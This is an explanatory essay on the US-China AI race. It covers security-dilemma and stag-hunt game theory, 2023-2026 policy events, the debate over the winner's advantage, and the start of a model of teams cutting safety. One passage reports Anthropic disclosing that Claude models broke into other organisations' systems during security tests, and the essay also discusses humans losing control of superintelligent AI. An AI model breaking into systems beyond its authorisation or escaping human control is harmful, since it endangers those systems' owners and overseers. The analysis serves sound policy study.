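# Why governments keep racing on AI despite public opposition: the United States and China

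## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Their companies compete to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and officials in Washington commonly describe this competition as a race between the two countries. In this debate, racing means choosing speed over caution because a rival might otherwise get ahead. In a YouGov (2026) poll in May, 71% of Americans said that AI development is moving too fast. President Donald Trump has nonetheless kept pressing for speed. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) quotes his declaration that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Why does an elected government speed up a technology that most of its voters think is already moving too fast,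 and does the rivalry with China justify it?

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. But on 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name covers everything US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), so an American official who says "super intelligence" may just mean an ordinary AI system such as a chatbot.

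### Who sets the pace

Private companies build the leading American models. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI decide how much computing power to buy, how long to test a model and when to release it. They are also close to the White House. On the day of the renaming order, leaders from these five companies and the chip designer Nvidia signed a document that Trump also signed. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, describes the document as an accord separate from the order.

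The president acts mainly through executive orders, which direct federal agencies. Fear of losing ground can influence these orders. In late May 2026, Trump postponed signing an AI order because he worried it could weaken America's lead, then signed a similar one on 2 June, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits the American lead to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Yet the same order also provides for secret government benchmarking of AI models and early government access to new ones, as heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports.

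Congress writes federal laws and budgets. At a hearing in June 2026, members of both parties backed keeping the American lead in AI, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026). The fifty states can pass their own AI laws unless the federal government blocks them through preemption, a federal rule that overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter.

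In China, the Communist Party sets the priorities, the state carries them out, and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build the models. The party and the companies do not always aim for the most advanced models. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy focus have pushed Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. Still, AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported before the two presidents met in September that both governments regard AI as critical to their economic and military strength.

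### What a government can do

Neither government has a single lever marked "speed". Each has several, and most of them work in both directions.

| Means | To speed AI up | To slow AI down |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Repeal rules; block state laws | Require tests, licences or a waiting period before release |
| Chips | Subsidise chip factories; ease sales | Cap the computing power a company may use for training |
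| Energy and land | Grant quick permits for data centres and power plants; offer public land | Refuse permits or connections to the grid |
| Military purchasing | Buy AI for the armed forces, which gives companies a large customer | Refuse to buy systems that fail safety tests |
| Research money | Pay for laboratories and shared computers | Move the money to safety research |

A government that applies the measures in the right-hand column lightly creates a slowdown, a deliberate reduction in the pace of development. Applying them fully creates a moratorium, which stops some kind of development for a time or until developers meet a condition.

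The Trump administration has mostly used the left-hand column. In July 2025 the president signed three executive orders in one day, on AI exports, ideological bias in the government's own AI tools, and faster building of data centres (HSToday, *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders to Boost Industry, Block Bias*). That November he created the Genesis Mission, which is meant to speed scientific discovery by connecting American AI infrastructure. The order creating it describes the country as being in a decisive race (TRT World, *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*).

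Export controls are US rules that limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. They do not fit the table because their purpose is to slow another country. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added a rule on remote access to American AI technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Remote access matters because a company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent time on one in another country.

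### The security dilemma

Most explanations of why states race start from the long-standing lack of a world government that can enforce promises between them. Each state therefore looks after its own safety. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the resulting security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. The others respond in kind, and everyone may end up worse off even though nobody wanted a fight.

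The table below uses invented numbers to show the trap as Washington might see it. The first number in each cell is the result for the United States and the second is the result for China. Higher is better.

| | China wants only to be safe | China wants to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 (China holds back too) | 0, 8 (China races) |
| **US races** | 3, 3 (China races in reply) | 3, 3 (China races) |

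The choice would be easy if Washington knew which column it was in, but it does not. Even a sincere promise from Beijing would not remove the doubt, since leaders change and, as Jervis notes, cannot bind their successors. So Washington may race to be on the safe side. That puts it in the bottom row, where both kinds of China behave alike. The United States then loses its chance to find out which one it faced, and it will probably read the Chinese response as proof of the worse one. Beijing can draw the same table with the names exchanged.

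### Two games and their stable outcomes

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The name comes from a story of two suspects in separate cells, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other.

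| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had held back.

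That result is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, which means that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. It is stable, even though both sides would do better if both held back. When both race, each gets 3, and a side that stops alone falls to 0, so both keep racing. When both hold back, each gets 6, but either can get 8 by racing, so restraint breaks down unless something outside the table, such as penalties for cheating, sustains it. Repetition can also help. Jervis points out that racing is the only rational choice if the two sides play once, but not if they play repeatedly without a known end.

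Now change one payoff. Let the side that races alone get 5 instead of 8.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt or assurance game. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together but lose it if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does (a payoff of 6 rather than 5) and to race if the other races (3 rather than 0). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both race. Which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other.

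Suppose Washington puts the chance that China will hold back at *p*. Restraint then earns the United States 6*p* on average, while racing earns 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*. Restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above three quarters, so a government that is 70% sure its rival will hold back will still race. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3 + 5*p* for racing, which exceeds 6*p* at every possible level of trust, so reassurance alone cannot make restraint the better choice.

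These sums depend heavily on the 0, which stands for the perceived strategic loss, the harm a government expects, rightly or wrongly, if its rival gets advanced AI first. Jervis argues that fear of this outcome is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. If a state that fell behind could still defend itself, so that the trust dilemma had a 2 in place of the 0, a chance of Chinese restraint just over 50% would be enough.

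Much of the dispute over AI is therefore about how much a country would gain by racing alone and how much it would lose by being left behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the winner might lose control of what it had built. Someone who thinks the gain is large and safe will see the same race as a prisoner's dilemma.

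The tables also simplify by treating each country as a single decision-maker with two choices. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argued in 1983 that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem they are meant to illuminate. Officials can also make the simpler mistake of overlooking a cell in the table. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, before Russia did. It compares the cases in which only Britain builds, only Russia builds, and both build. The writer recommends building without considering the case in which neither does.

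### What safety costs

One form of restraint, short of stopping, is safety investment. This is the money, staff, computing power and time that developers spend on making AI systems safe, including delays they accept for that purpose. For example, a company may pay researchers to test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, invite outsiders to attack the model before its release, or build tools that monitor it in use.

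Some of this work takes little time. Researchers can do part of it while a model is still in training, and a model that reliably follows instructions also sells better. The slowest part comes late, because testers need a finished model and the release has to wait for them. If they find a serious fault, the company has to retrain the model and test it again. Safety experiments also use chips that could be training the next model. Suppose the capability gap, the distance between the leading country's best models and the other's, is six months. If the leader delays by three months and its rival keeps going, the gap shrinks by half. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry gives companies and countries a reason to cut corners on safety, and that companies already do.

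### How an AI race compares with an arms race

Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but Jervis observes that such a navy was bound to menace any other state with a coast or colonies. When Americans argued over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country was strong enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". The argument over superintelligence in 2026 is similar. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify two familiar dangers in an AI race, that a rival overtakes you and that the race sets off a war.

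A navy can simply stop ordering battleships, whereas private companies develop AI mostly for civilian customers, so a government that slows it down gives up medical and commercial uses along with military ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume as Brundage, add that the civilian and military versions often work identically, so an inspector could hardly check one without seeing a state's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman disagree about superintelligence, because they expect a project to build it to be distinct from ordinary commercial AI. For now the evidence favours Vaynman and Volpe, since the companies building the most advanced AI also sell chatbots to the public.

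AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile arsenals. During the Cold War, each side could photograph the other's silos, but Rendall and colleagues note that measurements of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead, which adds to the fear described in the first table.

The biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is the danger to the builder. A warhead has no aims of its own. The remaining danger that Rendall and colleagues identify is that people could lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than they are, which would threaten the winner of the race as much as the loser. How likely this is remains in dispute, but the risk matters to the games because it lowers the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff falls far enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma.

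### Dates, 2023 to December 2026

- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- **17 October 2023:** The US Commerce Department tightens the export controls on AI chips that it introduced a year earlier.
- **30 October 2023:** President Joe Biden orders developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.
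- **1 November 2023:** The United States and China both sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, in Britain.
- **14 May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva.
- **16 November 2024:** Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **November 2024:** A congressional commission proposes a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach human-level general AI first, as Rendall and colleagues recount.
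- **20 January 2025:** Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order; on the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- **1 July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws.
- **23 July 2025:** Trump signs the three orders on exports, bias and data centres.
- **24 November 2025:** Trump creates the Genesis Mission.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
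- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs an order on AI innovation and security, less than two weeks after he put off signing a similar one.
- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi agree to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump orders federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".
- **November 2026:** The Commerce Department issues its rule on remote access to American AI technology.
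- **19 November 2026:** In Shenzhen Trump warns that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi asks for human control of AI, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.
- **20 November 2026:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the two leaders want humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
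- **Early December 2026:** Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, tells Congress that the company broke no trade laws, amid allegations that its restricted chips reached China.

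## The view that falling behind is the greater danger

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, the side that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result. Many people in Washington think that with advanced AI this result would be ruinous and perhaps irreversible, and so worse than anything haste is likely to cause. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September Bessent was putting it more strongly, saying at an event held by Breitbart, a conservative news site, that if China were "to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

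### The argument in four steps

Supporters of racing disagree about details, but their case usually runs like this:

1. Advanced AI brings economic and military power. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with Trump's declaration that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon people have ever made.
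2. The first country to get it may gain a lasting advantage. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took this view in November 2024. Its top recommendation was the "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as AI that equals or beats people at every kind of mental work, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, in a remark quoted by a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.
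3. China will not stop. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could catch up by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. In the previous decade, by Aschenbrenner's estimate, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.
4. An American slowdown would therefore move the advantage to Beijing without making anyone safer, because China would go on to build the same dangerous systems. When Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) asked whether people might lose control of AGI, commissioner Michael Kuiken accepted that there were risks but preferred "American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week".

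The claim that China will not stop is weaker than it looks, because its defenders present it as a precaution. Kuiken told Axios that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, and should not count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. Aschenbrenner admitted not knowing what the Communist Party intended, but likewise wanted the United States to plan for an all-out Chinese effort. Rendall and colleagues, writing in 2026, do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Planning for the worst is sensible when the precaution does little harm, but here the precaution is to race, which sets off the security dilemma.

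Republican leaders made this argument on 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Asked about a slowdown, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none, and said winning would itself help deal with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" but said losing the American edge would be "a national security threat".

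Members of Congress have used the argument mainly to resist regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, announced a May 2025 hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The same month, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters warned was needed to keep the country from losing to China (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The Senate later dropped the ban. Abiri, a law professor, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a month of extra speed helps national security more than removing any danger through oversight would.

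### Two ideas of what winning means

Aschenbrenner's race has a finish line. One side reaches superintelligence, and from then on the other can no longer defend itself.

The Action Plan describes a different contest. Its introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with experts' comments, predicts that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan compares this to the space race, but it is closer to the competition between operating systems, in which the one with the most users attracts the most software and so gains more users. The administration's summary of *America's AI Action Plan* lists measures that fit this idea, including removing regulation, enlarging the electricity grid, selling American AI to allies and closing loopholes in the export controls. It also lists research on controlling and testing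 AI systems, so the administration did not set safety aside altogether.

A country that lost this second contest would be poorer and less influential, but it could still recover. That is hard to reconcile with Bessent's claim that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. Officials use the language of final defeat to defend policies meant for a long commercial rivalry.

### Why an official might accept voters' displeasure

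Voters who think AI is moving too fast can punish a politician at the next election. ABC11 describes candidates of both parties distancing themselves from data centres while Trump continues to support the centres. Someone who believes the four steps has reason to take the electoral risk, because a party can recover from a lost election in a few years but could not, on this view, reverse a Chinese victory.

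If China pulled ahead after an American slowdown, the officials who ordered the slowdown would also be easy to blame. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that he worried less about regulation than about being "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

To an official, the harms of moving too fast look less pressing because they may never happen. If they do, many companies, agencies and foreign governments will share the blame, and the official may have left office by then. Abiri also cites work by Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon on biases that push decision-makers towards competitive strategies.

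The same reasoning, though, can be used to argue against racing. If nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory, then even a tiny chance of one outweighs any number of unhappy voters. But losing control of superintelligence would be just as permanent, so even a tiny chance of that would rule out racing. An official can get a clear answer only by dismissing one of the two dangers, as Trump did on 13 September when he complained that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen".

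That dismissal became harder to defend in 2026. On 1 September OpenAI said its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability, the level at which misuse could open new paths to severe harm. Eight days later Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Chen (2026) describes both announcements in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Officials who ignore such warnings will probably be blamed if something worse happens.

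### How much the winner would win

The case for racing depends above all on how much better off the first state to reach advanced AI would be than the second. This winner's advantage ranges from 0, where coming first makes no difference, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

Whether an American slowdown is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the winner's advantage, *w*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that total defeat by China and a serious AI disaster would each do the United States 100 units of harm, and that China coming first would do 100*w*. Suppose too that a slowdown raises the chance of China coming first by 20 percentage points and lowers the chance of a disaster by 5 points. On average, the slowdown then adds 20*w* units of harm and prevents 5, so it is worthwhile if *w* is below 0.25. If the disaster would be twice as bad, the threshold rises to 0.5.

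In this calculation, the fourth step of the argument affects how large the winner's advantage must be to justify racing. If China would cause the disaster anyway, an American slowdown prevents nothing, and racing is better for any *w* above zero. If a slowdown would make the disaster less likely, supporters need the advantage to be large.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect a large advantage is that AI can help build better AI. Aschenbrenner imagines the leader running billions of automated scientists and engineers day and night, and making a century of military progress in less than a decade.

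The same lead in months gives a larger advantage when AI improves faster. Suppose the rival stays six months behind. If AI systems double in ability each year, the leader's are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If they improve a hundredfold in a year, the leader's are ten times as capable. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones.

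Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead does in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be equally decisive.

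Many AI researchers think such an acceleration is possible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks. They also see an early stage of this process in the work AI coding agents now do for AI developers. But faster progress need not favour one country. If both countries' systems speed up research, and the one behind learns quickly from the leader, the gap may never become decisive. The Gulf War comparison is also limited, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

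### Nuclear weapons and cyberattacks

China has nuclear weapons, so even a much weaker China could answer an American attack by destroying American cities. A much weaker United States could likewise retaliate against China. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side having enough weapons that would survive a first strike.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could end nuclear deterrence. Better sensors might find even the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Swarms of mouse-sized drones might sabotage the missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived.

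The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that AGI will not make a country safe from its rival's nuclear weapons. The rival can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. An attacker would have to overcome all of these defences at once, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. So even a state with enormous economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more about AI helping individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, a danger that winning the AI race would not remove.

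Fearon's argument is stronger. The attacker in Aschenbrenner's scenario needs a series of inventions to work nearly perfectly on first use, while the defender needs only a few of its warheads to survive. In the trust dilemma, Fearon's argument raises the payoff for being left behind from 0 to about 2, which makes restraint reasonable at a much lower level of trust. The payoff stays below 6 because a state safe from invasion can still lose markets, allies and influence.

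Cyber power is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking could shut down a less advanced military before it fired a shot. AI systems have become very good at hacking since 2024, as the September disclosures show. But breaking into companies' networks is much easier than disabling a nuclear-armed state, especially one that expects the attempt. The attacker also could not be sure it had found every system that mattered.

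Beliefs about a decisive strike can do harm even if they are wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, argues that leaders act on what they think the technology can do, so a government that feared a disarming strike might attack first. Aschenbrenner also sees this danger, and expects strong incentives to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival's lead becomes permanent. If winning brought a large advantage, the period just before one side won would be the most dangerous part of the race, including for the leader.

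### Theft, copying and slow adoption

A lead is worth less if it does not last, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage could make any lead short-lived. Aschenbrenner complained that American laboratories guarded their secrets so poorly in 2024 that China could easily steal them. Someone could explain the key ideas behind a new model in a one-hour call, and a thief who copied the finished model would not need to train one.

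Chinese firms can also catch up without breaking in. In September 2026 Bessent told Congress that they "distill" American models, according to Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which gives it much of the same ability at lower cost. Bessent proposed that Americans develop more open-source models, which anyone can download, including Chinese companies. His proposal suits a competition for the largest share of the world's users much better than an effort to keep a decisive weapon out of Chinese hands.

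Abiri argues that leads in AI vanish within months because the technology spreads the way software does. By Abiri's account, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. These figures come from test scores before the middle of 2025, and systems with similar scores can differ greatly on harder work. They also describe ordinary progress, whereas Aschenbrenner's claim is about what happens once AI takes over the research. Still, they are evidence against assuming that a lead will last.

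An invention also has to pass through factories, procurement offices and training programmes before it changes an economy or an army, as Fearon and others have pointed out. In July 2026 Brian Jackson of RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the government, developed this point in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. The five contests in his "pentathlon" are reaching AGI first, putting AI to work in the economy, dominating the world market, applying AI in the military and avoiding a large-scale disaster.

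Jackson compares the race to AGI to a sprint that ends where a marathon begins, an image borrowed from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In the marathon, countries gain the benefits of AI year after year but also suffer its accidents and misuse, so the net benefit is what counts in the end. Jackson expects frequent accidents, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes combine in unforeseen ways.

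For example, suppose one country gets advanced AI two years before another. Each gains 10 units of benefit a year from it, but the first loses 4 a year to accidents, while the second, which prepared better, loses 2. The first is 12 units ahead when the second starts. The second then closes the gap by 2 units a year and catches up after six years.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on the leader leaving its rival in peace for those years. Jackson limits the claim to futures between radical abundance and catastrophe, and in those it is persuasive. There would be no marathon if the sprint gave the winner the power to stop others from competing.

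### Preparing to ride out the transition

Three months before Jackson's paper, RAND published a strategy that does not require knowing how large the winner's advantage would be. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, is itself a serious danger to American security. They propose preparing the United States to survive the arrival of AGI wherever it happens first.

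Their model is the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable as it got harder for either superpower to disarm the other. For AI, they propose making the American industry resilient, so that an attack or accident would not stop its progress, and developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. Neither measure calls for slowing AI down or depends on reaching AGI first.

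The strategy would make coming second less dangerous. A government that expects to survive a rival's success has less reason to cut corners, strike first, or treat a few months' lead as vital. But the defences would have to keep pace with an opponent whose AI may be better. If superintelligence can produce weapons no one has yet imagined, as Aschenbrenner expects, a less advanced state may not know what to prepare for. The strategy also does little about the risk of losing control of AI.

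Supporters of racing could still adopt most of it. Protected laboratories and hardened networks help the leader in a race as much as a follower, and Aschenbrenner also wanted the laboratories secured. The two sides disagree about what to do once the laboratories are secure.

### The supporters' replies

Supporters have an answer to most of these objections. Aschenbrenner replies to the point about slow adoption by arguing that a decisive advantage doesn't require miraculous technology. The coalition defeated Iraq in 1991 with weapons that were merely better. Supporters see theft as a reason to improve security rather than give up, since a well-guarded lead would last longer. Theft could also make a slowdown riskier, because a rival that stole an automated AI researcher and used it less cautiously might overtake the country that built it.

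People who hold this view can also use the narrowing gap to support it. If China is close behind, the United States would lose its lead sooner by pausing. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, interpreted Bessent's September warning as a sign of fear that Beijing may be catching up. But a close rival is a reason to hurry only if a small lead is very valuable. If leads disappear quickly and bring little benefit while they last, hurrying gains almost nothing.

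Their most substantial reply is that moving fast now would allow caution later. Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence is dangerous, and thinks its developers may need to stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control it. He argues that only a country well ahead could stop that long without being overtaken. A two-month lead would leave no margin, but with a two-year lead the United States could use some of the time for safety and then, once its victory was clear, offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. This works only if the lead becomes large and the government then uses it to slow down, which may be hard after years of warning that defeat would be final. If leads close within months, as Abiri argues, the United States will never have a two-year lead.

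Sarah Kreps argues for speed without assuming that the winner would gain a large advantage. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI, while each state is guessing what the other has, and that a faster and more open race would shorten this period. Her argument depends largely on openness, however, and states in a close race have strong reasons to hide what they can do.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts have had mixed results since 2024. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take over the leading laboratories and expected it to treat AI as a matter of national survival. Instead, Dubach notes, it made commercial deals and loosened export controls. A government that believed the winner would take everything would be unlikely to sell its rival what it needed to win. Washington's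 actions suggest that it expects a smaller advantage from winning than its speeches imply, although one branch of government may simply not be acting on what another believes.

Aschenbrenner's last reply is that a treaty, the alternative to racing, would not hold. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a secret programme to build more would have gained a cheater little. If a few months' lead on AGI were decisive, a secret programme could win everything, and the temptation to cheat would be too great. Bessent's position in November 2026 was less absolute. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a dialogue with Beijing about testing models and reporting serious incidents, but no commitment to slow down. Beijing can also object that a treaty would not hold. The strength of that objection, like that of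 the case for racing, depends on how large the winner's advantage would be. The smaller the advantage, the less there is to gain by cheating.

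## The view that both states are caught in a trap

Some people think a race can happen even if neither government is ambitious or reckless, whereas supporters of racing usually explain it by China's ambitions. Each government may respond sensibly to what the other might do, and together they produce a result that both would rather have avoided. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states in general compete because they need security, even when they do not want to dominate. If so, persuading leaders that the race is dangerous may not help much, because they may race even though they know it is.

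### When a security dilemma is severe

Security dilemmas vary in severity, since states would hardly ever be at peace if all of them were severe. Jervis argued that two conditions make some milder than others.

One factor is whether attacking is easier than defending. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, both sides can feel safe with modest forces, and an arms race gradually ends. If striking first gives a large advantage, even a peaceful state may attack in a crisis.

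The other condition is whether a rival can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. When it can, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and an aggressor reveals itself by what it buys. Combining the two conditions gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell attack from defence** | The worst case: peaceful states behave like aggressors | A milder dilemma, and the usual one in history |
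| **Rivals can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay | The safest case |

Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the worst case. Bismarck had won his wars quickly and easily, and most leaders expected the next war to go the same way, so they armed heavily and planned to strike first. Their mistaken belief was enough to make the dilemma severe, even though trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the governments had understood their own weapons, they would have been living in the safest of the four worlds.

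AI does badly on the second condition because, as Vaynman and Volpe point out, its civilian and military versions often work identically. Jervis writes that a nuclear power could show restraint by relying on submarine-launched missiles and giving up the means to hunt its rival's submarines. A developer of general-purpose AI has no obvious equivalent to give up.

The evidence on the first condition is mixed. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. In computer security, however, a tool that finds weaknesses helps defenders repair them as well as helping attackers exploit them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that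 a single balance can be defined, because analysts use the term for several things, including the temptation to attack, the damage done and the effort required.

Even a clear answer about whether attackers have the advantage might not settle how bad the situation is. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) argues that states suffer most when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter attacks and the wars that still break out are long and destructive. When attackers have a very large advantage, wars are more likely but shorter. Between two nuclear powers, however, a short war could be the worst kind.

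AI therefore belongs in the top row of the table, but people disagree about which column. Treasury Secretary Bessent speaks as though the United States were in the worst case when he says there would be no day after tomorrow if China won. As in 1914, that belief may be enough to create the trap, whether or not it is correct. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker power that was losing ground might even let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet "dead hand" system provides a precedent for doing.

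### How rivals come to cut safety

Jervis's account explains why states arm, but it doesn't show how much safety they would give up to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of that choice. It works as follows:

- Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill counts for much more than cutting corners.
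- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms every team equally. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

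In the first case, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Suppose the teams are the United States and China, µ and enmity are both 1, and both teams begin at full safety. If the United States cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. The extra point is worth 0.01 to the United States, which values its own success at 1 and China's at 0. But the cut also creates a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases that the United States would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so the United States makes the cut, and China reasons the same way.

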